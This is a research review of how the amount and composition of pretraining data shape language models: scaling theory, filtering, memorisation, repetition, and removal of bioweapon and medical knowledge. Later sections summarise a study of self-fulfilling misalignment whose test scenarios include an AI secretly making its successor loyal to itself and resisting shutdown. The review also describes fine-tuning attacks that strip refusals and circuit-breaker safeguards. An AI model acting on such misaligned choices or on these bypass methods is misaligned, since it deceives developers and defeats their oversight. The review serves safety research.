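The loss falls smoothly as data grow, but a model may still acquire particular abilities suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. If the pieces, or skills, are ranked by how often they help, the skill of rank k helps on a share of examples p(k) that follows a power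 law:

p(k) ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

They also assume that a model learns a skill once the training data contain at least τ examples of it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p(k) examples of skill k, so the model learns every skill up to the rank n at which D·p(n) = τ. Therefore, n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)).

Suppose that p(k) is 0.6/k² and a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill. In a million training examples, the most common skill appears 600,000 times and the tenth appears 6,000 times. The 77th appears 101 times and is the last one the model learns. With 100 million examples, the model learns 774 skills, which is about ten times as many from a hundred times the data.

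Learning any one skill barely changes the average loss. Skill 500, for example, becomes learnable at about 42 million examples, but it helps on only 2.4 examples in every million. Learning it takes the model from failing to succeeding on those examples. Thousands of such steps, each smaller than the last, add up to a smooth loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern with an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. They made some tasks much more common than others, following a power law. As they increased the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss fell smoothly, but the networks went rather abruptly from failing individual tasks to solving them.

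The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens that the models suddenly learned to predict at a certain size, but predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many skills at once, but that explanation makes the theory harder to disprove. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accepted that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

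They estimated α at 0.083 from Pythia's losses, much lower than the 1 in the example above. If that figure is right, training on 100 times as much data would teach a model about 70 times as many skills but cut the reducible part of its loss by only 30%. They also tried to measure the frequencies of skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is loose at best.

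Other mechanisms also produce smooth power laws, so a smooth power law is not itself evidence for the theory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the effect of more data from two measurable properties of language, and cites experiments in which power laws appeared even though the training data had no power-law structure. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that Michaud and colleagues' model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training, and proposes a "domino" model in which learning one skill sets off the next. If skills build on one another, models would not learn them strictly in order of frequency.

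The more limited claim that an average can hide sudden improvements has better support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

The theory has also led to a better formula for repeated data. In Michaud and colleagues' model, a network can run out of room for skills as well as examples of them. Xu and colleagues combined the two limits:

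L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how sharply one limit gives way to the other. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. These datasets are tiny, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for trillions of tokens.

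The new fit also puts E at 0.31, far below Besiroglu and colleagues' 1.82. The difference in the text the two groups used probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Estimates of how much of the loss more data could ever remove seem to depend heavily on the formula.

### Share and absolute count

A claim that appears on one web page in a billion would appear about three times in a corpus the size of the web portion of Dolma 3's final mix, which has about 3 billion pages. It would appear about 250 times in the Common Crawl releases that Ai2 started from, which contain about 250 billion documents. The claim's count is more than 80 times as high in the larger corpus, even though its share is the same.

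In the quantization model, whether an AI model can learn something depends on how many examples of it are in the training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the quantization model to compare neural network designs, states the condition as D ≥ T/p, where D is the amount of training data, p is the frequency of a task in the data, and T is the number of examples needed to learn it. If T were 100, a model could learn the claim from the larger corpus but not from the smaller one, even though the claim would be no more prominent in the larger corpus. A model can therefore learn things from a larger corpus that were too rare to learn from a smaller one, including things nobody intended it to learn.

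An auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 pages has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the claim in either corpus, because the chance depends only on the share of pages that contain it. The auditor would have to read about 700 million pages to have an even chance. Searching the whole corpus with software avoids this problem, but only if the auditor knows what to search for.

Hoffmann and colleagues similarly warned that larger datasets increase "the quantity (if not the frequency)" of toxic language, bias and private information, and argued that this made it more important to examine the data.

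The argument assumes that a corpus keeps the same composition as it grows, but the composition often changes, for example when a developer loosens a filter or adds a new source to get more data. Copies also complicate the count. If the 250 pages are reposts of one article, deduplication could reduce them to one, whereas it would keep most of them if they were worded differently. Training on the corpus four times would quadruple the count without adding information.

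The threshold of 100 is invented, and the real number probably varies a lot. A model might learn a name and a date from a few examples but need thousands to learn a method of proof. A small model may also use up its capacity on common material before it learns rare material. The quantization model also doesn't account for pages that contradict the claim. If those pages weaken the claim's effect, the claim's share of the data would matter after all. The experiments with planted documents, described later in this report, directly test the effects of count and share.

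### What the loss cannot predict

A behaviour can matter to users and still have almost no effect on the average loss. If a change in the data lowers a model's loss by 5 on one token in 10 million, the average loss falls by 0.0000005, which no developer would notice in a training run.

The loss also does not depend on whether text is true or desirable. A model lowers its loss by predicting a correct chemical formula, and also by predicting "electron microscopy" after "vegetative" on pages that contain the error. More data makes the model better at predicting its corpus, including the mistakes in it.

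Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows that an overall improvement implies little about particular behaviours. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large collection of test text. On MMLU it did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and moral scenarios. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%. An automatic classifier gave 25,000 passages generated by Chinchilla an average toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a difference Hoffmann and colleagues considered negligible. Nobody could have predicted from the two losses that truthfulness would improve, toxicity would stay about the same and performance on moral scenarios would get worse. Chinchilla was also much smaller than Gopher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data.

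More data of the same kind cannot correct a mismatch between what the corpus teaches and what the developer wants. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple case mathematically. A model learns to sort points into two classes, but the boundary used to label its training data is tilted away from the correct one. With unlimited data, the model learns the tilted boundary perfectly, so it still misclassifies 10% of points if the tilt is 18 degrees. Removing wrongly labelled examples can lower that error rate. Wang and colleagues also show that when the training data already match the goal, selecting better examples can only help the model reach the same result sooner.

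## Experiments that vary the amount of data

Researchers can test the effect of more text by training many small models on different amounts of it. Some of these experiments suggest that developers with enough computing power should use even more of the web than they do now. In others, increasing the amount of text a hundredfold did not teach models a skill that they learned from a few dozen well-chosen sentences.

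### Training on what filters throw away

Developers discard most of Common Crawl because models trained on the rest score higher on tests. Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering would still help a developer with unlimited computing power. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool that Li and colleagues had collected, and made five filtered versions of it. They made three of these with a single rule each: keep only English pages, drop pages that repeat themselves, or require common English words. They used the full set of RefinedWeb rules for the fourth and the much stricter DCLM filter for the fifth.

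The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, going over the text repeatedly, and kept adding training steps until the results levelled off or they ran out of computing power. They scored each version by the lowest loss of any model trained on it. They measured the loss on three collections of fairly clean English text, so a model gained nothing by learning to predict spam.

Unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as the computing budget grew. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered sample than on the four looser filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, once they had trained long enough. The best loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

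The DCLM filter left only about 14 million tokens of this small sample, so its models trained on the same few pages repeatedly, which might explain why they did worse. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better.

They also added deliberately bad text. They took extra web pages, shuffled the words in each, and mixed in up to eight times as much of this text as the original sample contained. A 330-million-parameter model ended with a lower loss when trained on these mixtures than when trained on the original sample alone, except with the eightfold mixture, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. Words such as "France" and "Paris" still tend to occur together in shuffled pages, so a large enough model can learn something from them. The models learned almost nothing from strings of random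 letters, but these strings did less harm to larger models. However, the shuffled pages made models worse at predicting the first word of a document, when nothing yet indicates whether the page is shuffled.

### How much computing power it would take

A real corpus is far larger than 670 million tokens, and the advantage of unfiltered text takes more passes to appear as the pool grows. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest pool before unfiltered text gave better results, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered text on the largest pool.

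They used these runs to estimate how much computation it would take for training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat training on its filtered version. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the data. Both were about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is roughly 2,000 times the researchers' figure for the largest pretraining runs so far and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. Both estimates use the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The full pool is also 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested, so the true figure could be very different.

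The evidence for filtering is strong at the training budgets developers have. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens from their filtered corpus, and it scored 64% on the MMLU exam questions. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of either filtered or randomly chosen web text. The models trained on filtered text did better on eight common tests.

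These results are compatible with Mohri and colleagues' because the developers had more text than they needed. In one of Li and colleagues' standard tests, the model trains on 138 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 7.85 trillion, so even a filter that discards 98% of the pool leaves enough text for the whole run without repetition. Filtering has a downside only when the model has to train on the remaining text more than once.

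It is less clear that developers should loosen their filters steadily as they use more computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compared models trained on the highest-scoring documents under stricter and looser cutoffs, and found no clear trend in the best cutoff as computation increased.

Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of choosing data carefully can also fade during training. They trained 160-million-parameter models on text from seven sources, either in equal amounts or in proportions set by one of five methods. Partway through training, one method was ahead by 3.5 points of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. By the end, the five methods had perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, and equal amounts gave 19.71.

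The benefit lasted when the models had to predict a kind of text missing from their training data. Wang and colleagues removed Common Crawl pages from the corpus and tested the models on them. The better-chosen proportions lowered perplexity from 49.2 to about 40 or 41, and the gap showed no sign of closing. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the one method they tried lowered perplexity by 5.3 points, compared with 9 for the smaller model. The benefit of filtering may therefore last longest when a developer wants something that the web supplies in the wrong proportions.

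These results do not show that unfiltered text is safe. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, which does not indicate whether a model will behave harmfully. They also checked for false statements by searching Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and asking OpenAI's GPT-5 mini whether each page supported the correct answer. In the four subjects they report, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. But a developer who dropped every filter because of these results would also bring back the adult sites and personal information that some filters remove.

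### Guessing the famous country

A falling loss can also hide changes in how a model arrives at its answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training corpus of Ai2's OLMo-2 models mentions France 212 million times and Brazil 67 million times. A model that picks the country mentioned more often will get this question wrong, but it will often be right about other pairs because large countries tend to be mentioned more.

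To find out which strategy a model was using, the researchers saved copies of it during training and asked each copy about many pairs of countries. They then fitted an equation to its answers:

p = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model chooses the first country. The n terms are the number of times each country has appeared in training so far, the v terms are the countries' areas, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so b measures only a preference for whichever country comes first or last in the question. They then removed one term at a time and recorded how much worse the equation predicted the model's answers. The term whose removal worsened the predictions most indicated the model's main strategy.

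Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus varying numbers of sentences that correctly compared two countries.

| Share of comparison sentences | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position; never the correct answer |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position; never the correct answer |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct answer from about step 2,500 |
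| 1% | Frequency, then the correct answer within 1,000 steps |

The early preference for frequently mentioned countries was almost identical in all four cases. It peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Models trained on too few comparison sentences then started naming the country in a particular position and kept doing so.

The threshold is between 110,000 and 1.1 million tokens of comparison sentences. This resembles the quantization model's assumption that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. But every run used the same total amount of text, so the share and the number of comparison sentences rose together, and the experiment can't show which one mattered. The equation alone also can't show whether a model that answers correctly compares areas or has memorised the pairs.

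To test whether word counts caused the early bias, Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned each country about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker. When the added sentences were balanced too, it nearly disappeared, and the correct answers emerged earliest. This is good evidence that word counts caused the early bias, though balancing the countries also changes the subject matter, for example by removing articles on United States politics and adding ones about fruit in Madagascar.

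The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare country areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter one after about a trillion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did and kept choosing by position.

Chan and colleagues tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, phrasing each as both "which is larger" and "which is smaller" or the equivalent. After 9 billion tokens of training, the model relied mainly on word frequency in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more famous option is usually wrong, so its answers were evidently not early signs of real knowledge. Since nobody altered OLMo-2's training data, these results can't prove that word frequency caused the bias in the large models, but they closely match the results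 of the small experiments.

Even late in training, the small models did better when the correct answer was the country mentioned more often. An auditor who tests only well-known examples could therefore overestimate what a model knows.

### Gaps that more text did not close

A tiny model can outperform one trained on 150,000 times as much text if the tiny model's corpus contains the right sentences. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) used BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

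One set concerns words like "herself" at the start of a sentence. "It's herself that Anna criticised" is grammatical, but "It's herself that criticised Anna" is not. A model with 124 million parameters scored 37.2% on this set after training on 100 million tokens of web text, and 36.2% after training on 10 billion. Llama-3 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

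Renduchintala and Bhatia then replaced 1% of the small corpus with documents written by another language model. These documents contained about 3,000 sentences of the required kind, and the small model's score rose to 78.9%. In a control with the same amount of synthetic text but none of these sentences, the score was 44.7%. When they replaced only 0.01% of the corpus, which supplied about 30 such sentences, the score still reached 72.3%, although the model was trained on each sentence 20 times.

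The experiment covered the nine sets on which the small model did worst, and the targeted text raised accuracy on eight of them. On the ninth, another set about pronouns, accuracy fell from 49% to 46%. Some of the gains were uneven. On one set, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 41.9% with the smallest addition, fell to 31.0% with ten times as much text, then rose to 69.4% with the largest addition. The control text also moved one score by 11 points, so small gains are weak evidence that the targeted text helped.

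The comparison with Llama is also narrow. Llama-3 70B scored higher over the whole of BLiMP, with 84.2% against the small model's 74.8% before the intervention. The researchers wrote the extra text to fit the patterns that define the test. Still, the experiment shows that a small network can learn the pattern, and that training on web text at the scale tested did not reliably teach it. If a construction is rare enough, adding ordinary text may provide too few examples of it or too many misleading ones.

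Larger models can also apply a general statement too rigidly. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether models know 199 associations, such as that airplanes are fast, and can adjust them to the situation. A model's confidence that an airplane is fast should rise if the airplane has strong engines, fall if its engines are broken, and barely change if it is red. Some of the associations were stereotypes about nationality and gender.

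The paper describes success rates as flat across model sizes, but the average combines two opposite trends. Pythia's smallest model, with 14 million parameters, handled irrelevant details such as colour correctly in 71.4% of cases, and the models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did so in 95.5%. For details that ought to strengthen the association, success fell from 81.9% in the smallest model to 51.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 49.7%. The Pythia models all learned from the same corpus, so comparing them doesn't directly show what more data would do.

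To examine the role of the data, Mun and colleagues invented two categories, "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They trained a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories mixed with sentences about these categories. When the added sentences only repeated the general statement, the model kept to it in 90% of cases where irrelevant details changed, but a strengthening detail raised its confidence in only 3%. With sentences that described how circumstances matter, these figures were 35% and 62%. A mixture of all the kinds of sentence gave the best overall result, at 51%. The evidence is modest because the study used only two invented categories and a very small model, but it suggests that repeating a claim teaches a model something different from explaining when the claim holds.

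### How much a model can memorise

Repetition also affects whether a model stores the exact wording of its training text. To measure how much a model can store, researchers must separate memorisation from general knowledge, because a model that answers a sum correctly may have memorised the answer from its training data or learned how to add.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treated this as a problem of file compression. If a model assigns a text the probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits. They compared the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of text. The number of bits saved by having the trained model as well as the reference is what they call unintended memorisation:

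memorised bits = −log₂ p(reference) + log₂ max[p(model), p(reference)]

To measure memorisation alone, researchers trained small models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 in total. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 2 million parameters can store roughly 10,000 of the sequences. Doubling the numerical precision used in training increased capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

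On real web text, where the models could also learn general patterns, they memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Just before that point, adding data made them worse at predicting new text. With more text than they had capacity to memorise, they memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to find patterns that many passages share.

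Models trained on small datasets could reproduce the rest of a training passage every time when given its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets succeeded no more often on training passages than on passages they had never seen, because they were completing predictable text rather than recalling it. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, so this finding applies to ordinary passages that appear once and doesn't rule out memorisation of a text that appears hundreds of times.

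If the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to commercial models, one with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. At a loss of about 2, each token takes 2.9 bits to store, so the model could memorise at most 10 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The same rough calculation gives about 6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 200 times as many parameters. A larger corpus leaves less room per passage only if the model doesn't grow with it.

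These percentages are upper limits, extrapolated from models of at most 20 million parameters to models up to 80,000 times larger. Other measurements of capacity are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from experiments that followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels. Capacity seems to depend on the material and the training as well as the number of parameters.

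### What repeated text does

The number of copies of a text in the training data has long been one of the best predictors of whether a model memorises it. *Merlin* (2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages from a corpus cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The same year, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 had about as much effect as going from 100 to 1,000. Shilov and colleagues later estimated that a near copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. Removing only exact copies therefore leaves much of the memorisation in place. Larger models also tend to memorise text after fewer repetitions, according to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025).

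How much a model memorises a text also depends on the size of the rest of the corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions at random, some once and others up to 256 times. They also removed matching documents from the original corpus, so they knew exactly how many copies each model had seen. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less.

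This result complicates the idea that only the absolute number of examples matters. One possible reason is that models can forget inserted text if they stop encountering it during training, as Wei and colleagues also found. In a longer run, more unrelated text separates one copy from the next. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive material in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. But dilution works only if the added text doesn't contain more copies, and collecting five times as much of the web may well add five times as many reposts of a leaked document.

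Repeated text can also make a model worse at everything else. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, updated a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues. In every run, 90% of the training tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% came from repeated documents. They varied the makeup of that 10% from many documents repeated a few times to a handful repeated thousands of times.

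The damage was greatest when the repeated set was medium-sized. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was repeating about 4.5 million tokens of text roughly 155 times. This raised the loss on new text by only a few per cent, but a model trained without repeated documents could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. A few repetitions of a large set are nearly as good as new text, and the model can memorise a very small set without much disruption, but a medium-sized set has enough influence to distort what the model learns in general. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple statistical model, so it probably isn't peculiar to language models.

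The most harmful number of repetitions fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. If the trend continued, the number would be about seven at 8 billion parameters, within the range developers deliberately use for their best text. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions at large sizes. Muennighoff and colleagues found little harm from training on an entire corpus four times, which spreads the repetition evenly instead of concentrating it in one part.

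Deduplication doesn't always improve a model's performance, even though it reduces memorisation. *FineWeb2* (2025), which introduced a multilingual corpus, trained models on 350 billion tokens per language before and after removing near copies, and performance in some languages improved little or not at all. The paper also recorded how many copies each surviving document had and used those counts to decide which documents to repeat. These counts would also help an auditor, because knowing that 10% of a corpus is duplicated doesn't reveal whether the duplicated documents appear twice or a thousand times.

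## Experiments that vary the composition of data

A developer can change what a model learns by swapping some training documents for others, without changing the total amount of text. Mohri and colleagues judged filters by general performance, but the experiments in this section each look at a single subject or kind of behaviour. Removing a subject from the training data reliably leaves the model knowing little about it, but attempts to change how a model tends to behave have had much less predictable results.

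### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models with ordinary knowledge of biology but little knowledge of biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually make a finished model refuse dangerous requests, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo this. O'Brien and colleagues expected a model to be harder to misuse if it had never learned the material on biological weapons.

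The filter has two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then searched the corpus for those terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further review. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, then read the rest and kept the documents that were only general biology. Because most documents needed only the word search, the filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

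The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A looser filter used the classifier on the midtraining data and removed 5.0% of it. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once, so that they saw as much text in total as the unfiltered model.

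The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

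The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers about the subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly broke this safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run that many could run more. They think the harder part would be finding good material to train on, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

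The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper before each question. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters more for current commercial models, many of which can search the web, than for the small models in the experiment. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model.

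The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed these false versions into the midtraining data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the field to guess well.

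### Removing individual tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a filter that removes only the medical words and phrases from training documents, with the goal of removing medicine while keeping biology. If a page about genetically modified sweet potatoes contains one sentence about vaccines, a filter that works on whole documents has to either discard the whole page or keep the sentence about vaccines. The paper used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

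The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens as context but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a marker, so the model never sees it.

Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford obtained labels by applying a sparse autoencoder to the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's activity into features that tend to respond to particular topics. They selected 600 features that respond to medical text, labelled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the labels to neighbouring tokens. Then they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels, and its error rate was about 11%.

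For a given amount of medical knowledge removed, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. The largest models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model's answer to a health question included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not drop.

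To express the effect as a single number, Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered models trained on less computation:

slowdown = C / C′

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

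The effect is easier to picture in terms of model size. If training tokens rise in proportion to parameters, computation rises with the square of model size. A model of 1.8 billion parameters trained with token removal therefore had the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, and one trained with document filtering had that of an unfiltered model of about 330 million. The smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be extrapolated from the trend in larger models.

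Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately from the 7,000-fold slowdown, which doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered one, and compared filtering with RMU, a method for making a trained model forget a subject. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as the RMU model did, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

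Errors in the labels made the filter much less effective. Flipping even a small share of the labels at random greatly reduced the slowdown. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge.

### Stories about how AI behaves

Web text contains many accounts, in fiction and in AI safety research, of AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns from this text how AIs are expected to act might act the same way when told that it is an AI assistant. Such a model would be misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

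Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One used ordinary text, and another used text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's data, these documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and in the other's, they described AI systems that behaved well.

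The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, which included both orders of the answers.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
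|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content would score 50%, so models with almost no preference could score either 45% or 51%. The harmful stories also made no difference on the second set of questions. Because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, the researchers did only one per condition, so the six-point rise is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse. The fall to 9% is far too large to dismiss for the same reasons.

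It is less clear what the aligned stories taught the model. Tice and colleagues generated the documents from the test questions, with an average of more than 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 questions, which is close to teaching to the test. The model improved just as much on the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook and had no documents written for them. But a single AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and on similar themes.

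Other results from the study suggest that the training taught a fairly narrow lesson. The researchers also tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI companion, but this worked much less well than the documents based on the questions. These stories lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy in a personality test but barely changed the five standard personality traits. A commenter on an early draft also suspected that much of the effect of the question-based documents came from their similarity to the questions.

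Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were not capable enough for more realistic tests.

### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned stories.

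In the later version of *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. In the earlier draft, posted for comments in December 2025, it ended up worse. When the models had no instruction to behave well, it made misaligned choices 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on ordinary text. The draft used about 400 million tokens of these stories, or 0.8% of the midtraining data, whereas the later version used 5.5 billion tokens spread over base training and midtraining. The later version also reports that such stories can leave a model worse after post-training if they come near the end of base training. An auditor who found such stories in a corpus could not tell from their number alone whether they had made the finished assistant better or worse.

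Aligned stories also worked well when added late in training. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them in a short extra stage after midtraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many tokens of them throughout training. Training on the stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

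### Whether to remove toxic text

Harmful text might help a model behave well later if post-training can use what the model learned from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with insults and hate speech. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They prompted the models with text about minority groups and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100.

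| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

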